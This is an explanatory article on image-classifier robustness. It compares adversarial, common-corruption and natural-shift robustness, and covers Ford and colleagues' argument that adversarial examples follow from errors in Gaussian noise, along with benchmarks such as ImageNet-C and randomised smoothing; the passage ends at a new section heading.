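# Adversarial robustness compared with robustness to common corruptions and natural distribution shift

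## Three kinds of robustness and how each is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all good classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled images instead of following hand-written rules. The usual measure of a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Its robustness is how well that accuracy holds up when the images change in ways that would not confuse a person.

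A network that correctly labels a photograph of a teapot on a kitchen table can still fail in at least three ways. Someone with access to the network can search for changes to the pixel values that are too small to see but change the label, producing an adversarial example. Fog, blur or sensor noise can degrade the picture without anyone trying to fool the network. Or the network can mislabel a sharp photograph of a different teapot on a bathroom floor, taken from an odd angle. Researchers call resistance to these failures adversarial robustness, corruption robustness and robustness to natural distribution shift, respectively. They disagree about whether the failures share a cause, and therefore about whether fixing one should help with the others.

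Most of the experiments behind that disagreement date from 2019 to 2021. They used convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the whole image, and two labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes.

### One error set, measured in two ways

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colour values each), so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the error set E of a classifier as all the points in that space that the classifier gets wrong. They assume throughout that the damage to an image does not change the right answer: a foggy teapot is still a teapot. Write p for the distribution of clean images and q for the distribution of corrupted ones, for instance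 clean images with random noise added. Then:

- corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E), for x drawn from q
- adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), for x drawn from p

Here E is the set of images that the network gets wrong, d(x, E) is the distance from the image x to the nearest image in E, and ε is a fixed radius. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly corrupted image falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the chance that a clean image has no error within distance ε. When ε is zero, this equals clean accuracy, because an image that the network gets wrong is at distance zero from E. Adversarial robustness never rises as ε grows. An adversarial robustness figure therefore means little without the radius and the distance measure.

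Both quantities depend on the same set E, but the most important difference between them is that corruption robustness is an average and adversarial robustness is a worst case. If the network labels 990 out of 1,000 noisy copies of the teapot correctly, the ten mistakes lower its corruption robustness on that image by one percentage point. But if even a single point of E lies within ε of the clean teapot, the image counts as a complete failure of adversarial robustness, however small the region of errors around that point. A thin sliver of E close to the image can therefore cause this failure while barely reducing the average. The definitions don't determine whether the error sets of real networks contain such slivers or are large, plain regions whose edges happen to come near the image.

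Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, make the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance. Their formula for adversarial robustness is a little loose because it puts the minimum over perturbations outside the probability. Read literally, this means one perturbation for all images. An attacker normally picks a separate perturbation for each image, and Ford and colleagues' version allows this.

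Adversarial robustness is also harder to measure than corruption robustness. To measure corruption robustness, researchers corrupt the test images, run the network and count its mistakes. Measuring adversarial robustness requires finding the error nearest to each test image, and Ford and colleagues point out that doing this exactly means solving an NP-hard problem (one with no known fast general method) for every image. In practice, researchers search for errors and report how often they find none. Because the search can miss errors, the published figures are upper bounds on robustness, and a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, of the hundreds of papers proposing defences, they knew of only one whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

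### Distances and the search for errors

The distance in these definitions is usually an Lp norm, which reduces a list of pixel changes to one number. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation that shifts every one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. A perturbation that changes only one value, by 0.5, has size 0.5 in both norms. It is far outside an L-infinity limit of 8/255 but well inside an L2 limit of 1.7.

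An image's Lp ball is the set of all images within Lp distance ε of it. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes an L-infinity radius of 8/255 as the standard choice for CIFAR-10 and notes that common corruptions lie very far from the clean image in Lp distance. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a lot, even when a person can still read the picture easily. A small Lp ball around a clean image therefore contains almost nothing that looks like fog, so it is not obvious that protection inside the ball should help outside it.

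The standard way to look for errors inside the ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their method. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when the network's output is far from the correct label. For an L-infinity ball the steps are:

1. Start from the clean image or from a random point in the ball.
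2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This tells, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the valid range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

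Ford and colleagues used 100 rounds with a step size of ε/25 in their robustness tests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a variant that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

A network's loss has many peaks, so PGD could get stuck on a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The searches ended at many different points, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This led them to conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The experiments support the conjecture well, though isolated higher peaks could still exist. A network can also withstand PGD without being robust. Some defences made the gradients vanish, which kept PGD from finding errors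 that were still there.

### Two ways of training on perturbed images

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image in each ball. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the weights, x an image, y its label, L the loss, δ a perturbation and S the set of perturbations the attacker may use, such as the L-infinity ball of radius ε. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The next batch needs fresh perturbations because the update changes which perturbations raise the loss most.

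Adversarial training helps, but it leaves networks far from fully robust. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against an iterated attack with full access to the network. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist such attacks than to classify clean images. Training with PGD is slow because each attack takes many steps. Training with the one-step attack only doubles the computation, and Kireev and colleagues use it for small radii, where it performs as well as PGD. At larger radii, a network can learn to resist the one-step attack while remaining vulnerable to the iterated one. The experimenter is free to choose the radius before training starts, and much of the later argument depends on that choice.

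Gaussian data augmentation is simpler because it involves no search. It adds random noise to each training image, drawn independently for every pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and trains the network on the result with the original label. Ford and colleagues draw a new σ each time, uniformly between zero and some upper limit, so that the network sees weak noise as well as strong. Others fix σ, and some leave half of each batch without noise.

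In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ almost always has an L2 length close to σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values, so the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it rather than filling the space near it. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1, the shell has a radius of about 5.5, three times the L2 length of the longest perturbation that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits. Kireev and colleagues stress that noise training at a fixed σ therefore lowers the average loss over the shell, which guarantees nothing about the region inside it, whereas adversarial training lowers the maximum loss over a ball.

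Training on noise does not eliminate errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15 until it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images, but its accuracy on noisy test images was only 77.5%. Still, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise (noise that grows with pixel brightness) was enough to match the best earlier results for a standard network on the main corruption benchmark.

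### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, a benchmark for robustness to common corruptions, by using software to corrupt the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 corruptions in four categories. The noise category contains Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which arises because light arrives in discrete units; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The blur category imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather category contains snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness. The digital category contains changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and artefacts from JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the software varies a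 corruption between images, so the fog, for example, is not identical in each one. CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to the CIFAR-10 test images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and provide four extra corruptions for tuning. This rule is hard to follow strictly when the training method itself adds noise. Ford and colleagues dealt with the overlap by leaving Gaussian noise out of their overall averages, but they kept shot and impulse noise, which are similar to it.

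Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of errors would let the hard ones dominate. The benchmark's main score, the mean corruption error or mCE, corrects for this by comparing each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For a corruption c, with sums over the five severities s:

CE(c) = Σ error of the network on c at severity s / Σ error of AlexNet on c at severity s

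The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, and lower is better. In an invented example for fog, AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the images at the five severities, and a newer network misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. These error rates sum to 350 for AlexNet and 250 for the newer network, so the newer network's CE for fog is 250/350, or 71%.

To measure how much of that gain is robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at each severity before dividing. If the clean error is 40% for AlexNet and 20% for the newer network, fog raises both error rates by 30 percentage points on average, and the relative corruption error is (250 − 100)/(350 − 200), or 100%. By this measure, the newer network is more accurate on both clean and foggy images but no more robust than AlexNet.

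Real networks of the period looked much like the invented one. The table lists the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many of these experiments start from.

| Category | Corruption error of ResNet-50, in % (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 |
| Blur | defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 |
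| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 |

Compared with AlexNet, ResNet-50 has a clearly better mCE (76.7%) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105%). Papers that use CIFAR-10-C often skip the comparison with AlexNet and report average accuracy.

An average over 15 corruptions also depends on which 15 are chosen. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, objected that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no rotations, shifts or objects blocking the view. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), they trained identical networks, each on a single corruption, and measured how much training on one helped with another. The noises, the blurs and pixelation overlapped heavily. A network that Rusak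 and colleagues had trained against worst-case noise had a mean corruption error (mCE) 21 points lower than a standard ResNet-50 on those eight corruptions, but only 5 points lower on the other seven. The 2021 paper also tested two corruptions missing from ImageNet-C, a blank border and a blank square over part of the picture. Three of the four networks known for good ImageNet-C scores did worse than the standard network on both. A better mCE is decent evidence of resistance to noise and blur, but weaker evidence of anything broader, and it can hide losses on individual corruptions, as happens with fog and contrast.

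ImageNet-C is still in use. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of vision models, includes it but drops the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object. At that severity, the assumption that a corrupted image keeps its label becomes less reliable, and some of the images counted as errors are ones that a person could not identify either.

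The file format is a more awkward problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues compared the released files with images that they corrupted in memory and fed straight to the network without saving. Inception v3, another convolutional network, which they had trained with Gaussian noise, scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise in memory and 10% on the released files. In one example, the network labelled the uncompressed version "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52% confidence, though a person can hardly tell the two apart.

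The way the corrupted images are saved can change a conclusion about whether a method gives a large or a marginal gain. Over all five severities of Gaussian noise, noise training raised the accuracy of Inception v3 from 40.3% to 67.5% when Ford and colleagues corrupted the images in memory. On the released files, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.3%. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its images come as uncompressed arrays.

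### New photographs

A natural distribution shift is a change in the test data that comes from collecting new photographs rather than editing existing ones. Nobody can write a formula for such a shift, and there is no original image from which to measure a distance, so neither an Lp ball nor a severity scale applies. This definition follows *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which measures effective robustness, a network's accuracy on the new photographs beyond what its clean accuracy predicts.

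ImageNetV2 is the mildest well-known example. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) introduced this test set, which repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as possible, and the accuracy of existing networks still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo et al., 2019) introduced a harsher test, for which people photographed objects in their own homes with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and reported a drop of 40 to 45%.

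### Three positions

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples follow from errors on noisy images. They reason that networks fail on noisy images often enough that we should expect errors very close to clean images too, and that progress on either problem should bring progress on the other. Laugros and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial robustness and robustness to common corruptions are independent, so a network can gain one without the other. Kireev and colleagues argue that the effect of adversarial training on robustness to common corruptions depends on the training radius, and that it helps when the radius is small enough.

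## The case that adversarial examples follow from errors in noise

Adversarial examples seemed strange when researchers first found them because they lie so close to images that the network gets right. A CIFAR-10 network may correctly label 99 out of 100 copies of a picture with random noise added, yet mislabel the picture after a well-chosen change twenty times smaller than the noise. Ford and colleagues argue that the one noisy copy in a hundred that the network gets wrong is already good evidence of an error very close to the original. We therefore don't need to suppose that the error set has an odd shape, with thin slivers that reach towards almost every image.

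The argument depends on how distance behaves in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it is easiest to follow for the simplest error set.

### The half-space model

A network's decision boundary is the surface in image space where its predicted label changes. Suppose this surface is flat near a clean image x₀. Noise doesn't change the correct label, so the network misclassifies every point on the far side of the surface. The error set E is therefore a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a plane. Let d be the distance from x₀ to the plane.

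Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. For a CIFAR-10 image the noise has 3,072 components, but only the part that points straight at the plane matters, because movement parallel to the plane never crosses it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noisy image is an error if that variable exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore

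μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes the distance positive, since Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through the case of a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the original point. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but the typical length of the noise does, at about σ√n. In three dimensions, a typical noisy point is 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the nearest error.

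The noisy copies lie near a sphere centred on the image, and the boundary plane cuts a cap off that sphere. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass close to the centre. Random noise moves the image a long way, but almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, while an attacker who knows where the boundary is can move the image straight towards it.

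The formula also shows how slowly the boundary recedes as a network gets better at noisy images. These are the distances it gives for σ = 0.1:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a billion makes the nearest error only 2.6 times as far away. Ford and colleagues make the same point with very strong noise on ImageNet. At σ = 0.6, the error rate has to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before an attacker needs a perturbation with an L2 length above 5, and a person can hardly see changes smaller than that. If the half-space model is right, a network that makes any measurable number of mistakes in heavy noise will have adversarial examples that look identical to the clean image.

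### How flat real boundaries are

Ford and colleagues credit the linear calculation to earlier work. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the random noise needed to change a linear classifier's decision is √n times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, up to a constant factor, where n is the number of input dimensions. They extended the result to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough for the distance and the number of dimensions involved.

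They tested the theory on real networks by picking a random subspace with m of the n dimensions and searching for the smallest perturbation inside it that changed the label. If the boundary is flat, this perturbation should be √(n/m) times as long as the smallest one overall, which is ten times as long when m is a hundredth of n. For four convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured lengths at that setting were on average 4 to 10% above the prediction. The match is close, but the test covers directions that are mostly random rather than wholly random, and individual results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 varied much more than the averages.

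Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced the assumption that the boundary is flat with a weaker one, that it fits between two parallel planes near the boundary point closest to the image. They recovered the same √n factor for ordinary Gaussian noise. For noise that is correlated between pixels, the factor depends on how much of the noise points towards the boundary. So for a corruption such as fog, we can't infer the distance to the nearest error from how often a network fails unless we also know how much of the corruption points towards the boundary.

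*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent direct measurements of boundary distance and curvature around CIFAR-10 test images. The boundaries curved less along random directions than along adversarial ones. Gaussian noise moves images in random directions, so this result supports the half-space model fairly well. Adversarial training made the boundaries even flatter.

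But Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary comes close to an image in many directions. They searched for the nearest error, then for the nearest error at right angles to the first, and so on. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became visible only after more than 50 such directions. A single flat boundary could not produce this result, because a path at right angles to the shortest one runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The boundary around the image must therefore be curved or have many flat pieces.

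The half-space formula assumes a single flat error boundary, but its estimate is still roughly right when there are many. Suppose an image has 50 flat boundaries at right angles to one another, all at the same distance, and noise with σ = 0.1 crosses at least one of them 1% of the time. Each boundary then accounts for about 0.02% of the noisy copies, which puts it at a distance of 0.35. The formula gives 0.23, which is too small by a factor of 1.5, but the nearest error is still about 16 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

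### Distances measured with attacks

To test the half-space model, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies of each test image, and the L2 distance from the image to the nearest error that PGD could find. If the boundary is flat, the distance should be 2.33 times σ.

They did this for three CIFAR-10 networks: an ordinary one, one trained with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.4), and the adversarially trained network released by Mądry and colleagues. For ImageNet they used an ordinary Inception v3 and one trained with Gaussian noise. They plotted median values for groups of 50 images, and most points lay close to the line that the half-space model predicts. Adversarial examples were therefore about as far away as expected for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise.

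The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, with errors farther away than the half-space model predicts. Both kinds of training increased σ and the distance to the nearest error on average, but noise training increased σ more, and adversarial training increased the distance more. If the model held exactly, the two would always grow in proportion. The measurements support a strong link between them, but a training method can still improve one somewhat more than the other.

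PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, which the half-space formula predicts at σ = 0.43, so the plots cannot show whether the prediction holds for more robust images.

A photograph of a panda from ImageNet shows where the half-space model works and where it can fail. With noise of σ = 0.08, a typical noisy copy was about 31 away from the original, and the network labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle". For that error rate, the half-space formula predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at one particular wrong label found one at 0.189, a good match given that the noise was more than a hundred times as long. However, an attack allowed to reach any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri" (a kind of lemur). A flat boundary that close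 would put about 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so the indri region is not a half-space unless the network labelled that many noisy pandas as indris.

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of image space, each passing through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD. In their main examples, the two errors belong to the same connected region, whose edge is nearly straight. The PGD error differs from the other errors in the slice only in its distance from the clean image. Some other slices fit this pattern less well. In one, the PGD error and the random error have different labels and lie in different regions.

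Their most persuasive demonstration may be in one of the slices. For a single CIFAR-10 image, they collected many errors by adding noise with σ = 0.05, which the network misclassified about 1.7% of the time. Each error was roughly 2.8 away from the clean image. The average of these errors was only 0.33 away, and the network still misclassified it, though with 55% confidence. PGD found an error 0.12 away.

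The half-space model explains why averaging works. Each noisy error consists of a small step across the boundary and a much larger sideways movement. The sideways movements point in different directions and cancel when averaged, while the small steps all point the same way and remain. The average of any points in a half-space also lies in it. If the errors had come from separate slivers scattered around the image, their average would probably have been an ordinary, correctly labelled picture. Ford and colleagues thus got close to an adversarial example using only random noise and averaging, at least for this one image.

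### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The half-space model is an approximation that may not hold for a given network. Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its error set. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) credits the inequality to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975).

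The oldest isoperimetric problem is to find the shape of field that needs the least fence for a given area, and the answer is a circle. In the Gaussian version, the size of a region is the probability that a random noisy image lands in it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) states that, among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space grows the least when a margin of width ε is added around it.

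For a fixed error rate in noise, no arrangement of the errors keeps them further from the typical noisy image than a half-space does, because a half-space has so little edge for its size. Suppose that the errors make up 1% of the noisy copies and form one half-space. If we split them into two half-spaces on opposite sides of the image, with 0.5% each, both planes lie further out than the single plane did. But together they have more edge where noisy images are common, so more noisy images lie close to an error. Breaking the errors into small scattered pieces puts even more noisy images close to an error.

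In symbols, let x be a noisy copy of the clean image, let μ be the share of noisy copies in E, and take σ = 1 for now. The inequality is

P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε)

To get the form that Ford and colleagues use, choose ε to be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. The left side is then one half. Since Φ(0) is also one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε can be at most zero. For general σ and an error rate below one half, this becomes

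median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space. The right side is the same expression as before, so in the example with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies must lie within 0.23 of an error. Changing the network can raise this limit only by reducing its error rate in noise.

The distance in this theorem is measured from a noisy image, while the distance in the half-space model is measured from the clean one. A CIFAR-10 classifier could, in principle, be right about every image within 5.71 of a clean picture and wrong about everything beyond. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would land outside that radius. A typical noisy copy would be 5.54 from the clean picture and therefore 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean picture, however, would be 5.71 from any error, which would make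 it extremely robust. Real networks are unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that errors in noise logically imply adversarial examples only for noisy images. For clean images, the conclusion also depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks come to the limit. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, used 200 steps of PGD to search for the nearest error to each, and took the median distance. All five networks were already close to the best possible distance for their error rates, so they had almost no way to increase it except by making fewer errors in noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a greater distance between noisy images and errors than the ordinary network, mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

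Later theory builds on the same geometry. *Improved Estimation of Concentration* extends the inequality to Gaussian noise whose strength varies by direction and to other Lp norms with p of at least 2. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) uses half-spaces as the robustness benchmark for efficient learning algorithms, because so few inputs lie near a half-space's boundary. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) connects robustness to learning theory through Gaussian surface area, which measures how much boundary a classifier has where Gaussian inputs are common. These results concern idealised data, so they support the geometry more than the claim that it applies to image networks.

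### From accuracy in noise to guaranteed robustness

The argument so far has been that errors in noise imply nearby adversarial examples. Randomised smoothing instead turns good accuracy in noise into a guarantee against attacks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which credits the guarantee to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, describes the basic construction. A new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, runs the original network on many copies of an image, each with separately added Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer.

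If a classifier gives the same label to a share p of an image's noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below σ Φ⁻¹(p) can change the majority label. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, this radius is 0.23, the same as in the half-space example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this by the overlap between noisy copies. When two images are close together, the noisy copies of one look much like those of the other, so a label with a large majority around the first image must also have a majority around the second. The smallest perturbation can change the majority label when the errors fill a half-space, as in the earlier example.

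*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) notes that the guaranteed radius depends closely on how consistent the underlying network is in Gaussian noise. This strongly supports Ford and colleagues' general view, since it makes accuracy in noise sufficient for some adversarial robustness. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The underlying network, run once on a clean image, may still have errors much closer to that image than 0.23.

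### Training against one and testing on the other

If adversarial examples and errors in noise have a common source, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this with the same kinds of training. Gaussian data augmentation did make networks more robust to small Lp perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. They measured robustness to common corruptions on CIFAR-10-C. The overall scores below are theirs, and the other rows are averages of the accuracies they list for individual corruptions.

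| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in % | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, without Gaussian noise | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Speckle, shot and impulse noise | 58.5 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Five kinds of blur | 74.6 | 81.8 | 76.5 |

Gaussian training and adversarial training have almost the same overall score, but Gaussian training helps more with noise, as one would expect, while adversarial training helps more with blur.

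The best evidence for the argument is that adversarial training gives 82.8% accuracy on shot noise, compared with 59.3% for ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was not trained on random noise of this kind, and its training perturbations were much shorter than the noise in the test. The half-space model predicts this transfer, because moving a flat boundary away from the clean image also moves it away from the noisy copies.

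The blur result is harder to interpret. More than three quarters of the average gain from adversarial training comes from frosted glass, where accuracy rises from 51.1% to 80.2%. On defocus and motion blur, the adversarially trained network is slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. Both methods also reduce accuracy on fog and contrast. The half-space model for Gaussian noise does not explain these differences, and Ford and colleagues say the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

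The amount of noise matters too. Training with σ = 0.4 instead of 0.1 lowered the overall score to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's. On ImageNet, however, training Inception v3 at σ = 0.4 raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% on the corruptions that Ford and colleagues could apply in memory.

Adversarial training often lowers a network's clean accuracy, but Ford and colleagues see no contradiction in saying that it makes networks better in general. They argue that adversarial robustness is linked to accuracy on noisy images, which can rise while accuracy on clean images falls slightly.

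Some, but not all, other experiments support the idea that noise training removes adversarial errors. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial image task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary training on nearly unlimited data left adversarial errors almost everywhere. Allowing only perturbed images that the task itself could have produced removed 90% of these errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where a person would also find the images difficult.

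Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) got a much less encouraging result in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found that adding even strong noise during training did little to reduce the share of images open to attack and lowered accuracy considerably. The results may disagree partly because the two groups measured different things. The half-space model predicts that noise training will move errors further away, but an image whose nearest error has moved from 0.2 to 0.4 is still open to attack.

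More recent evidence suggests that Gaussian noise is more closely related to attacks than other everyday image corruptions are. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes a defence that adds random noise to a network's internal activity, shaped to match how that activity changes when the input changes. Noise modelled on the response to Gaussian-noised images protected against attacks about as well as noise modelled on the response to the attacks themselves, though slightly less well at small radii. Noise modelled on the other everyday image changes tested was less effective. This fits the geometric argument, which applies to Gaussian noise but not necessarily to blur or fog.

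### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues also conclude that accuracy in Gaussian noise can help identify defences that withstand PGD only because they hide the gradients. Measuring this accuracy requires no gradients and no search, so hiding the gradients cannot distort it. Under the half-space model, a defence that moves the errors further away should also reduce the network's errors in noise.

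"Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise" measured accuracy in Gaussian noise for a group of ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. Some of these defences first simplify the image, for example by JPEG compression or by using fewer brightness levels. Others resize and pad the image at random, or try to remove the perturbation with a denoising network. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on noise clearly did. Testing the defences in noise would have given their inventors an early warning that they might not work.

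For this reason, Ford and colleagues recommend that papers on adversarial defences also report results on a corruption benchmark such as ImageNet-C. Their published abstract presents test error in noise as a measure that is practical to compute. Testing on a broad set of corruptions can also reveal damage that testing with attacks alone would miss, such as the loss of accuracy on fog and contrast. A system that fails on randomly corrupted images is also insecure, because an attacker can try random corruptions until one works.

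Some recent papers report both adversarial and corruption robustness. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests a new form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C and finds an average gain of 0.57% over the next best method. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) lists average scores for common corruptions next to scores for FGSM and PGD attacks on seven sets of medical images. Such averages combine Gaussian noise with blur, compression and other corruptions. The check that Ford and colleagues propose requires a separate score for Gaussian noise, because a gain on blur could hide the lack of any gain on noise.

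Failing a noise test is a good reason to distrust a defence, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the defence works. Using nearly the same geometry as Ford and colleagues, Sutton and colleagues prove that when an image lies near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise of a given length will push it across shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, about 90% of the test images had an adversarial example, but 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as long as the adversarial one produced an error for only 2.6% of those images. With a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, perturbations up to ten times as long produced an error for only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

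These numbers are compatible with the claim that noise reveals adversarial examples, because the two groups used very different amounts of noise. In Ford and colleagues' example, the noise has to be 24 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to cause errors 1% of the time. For ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, it has to be about 170 times as long. A useful noise test therefore needs noise strong enough to make an ordinary network err often, and it should compare error rates between networks. A researcher who sees no errors under mild noise learns very little about how close the nearest error is.

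*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares average-case and worst-case robustness in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy a model loses by withstanding all but a small fixed share of perturbations shrinks to zero, but the accuracy it loses by withstanding every perturbation does not.

Accuracy in noise also does not rank defences correctly by their robustness to attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian training beats adversarial training by about ten percentage points on noise, but adversarial training protects better against attacks. Testing in noise can also lead researchers to reject a defence that works. One adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations but less accurate in noise.

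## The case that the two kinds of robustness are separate properties

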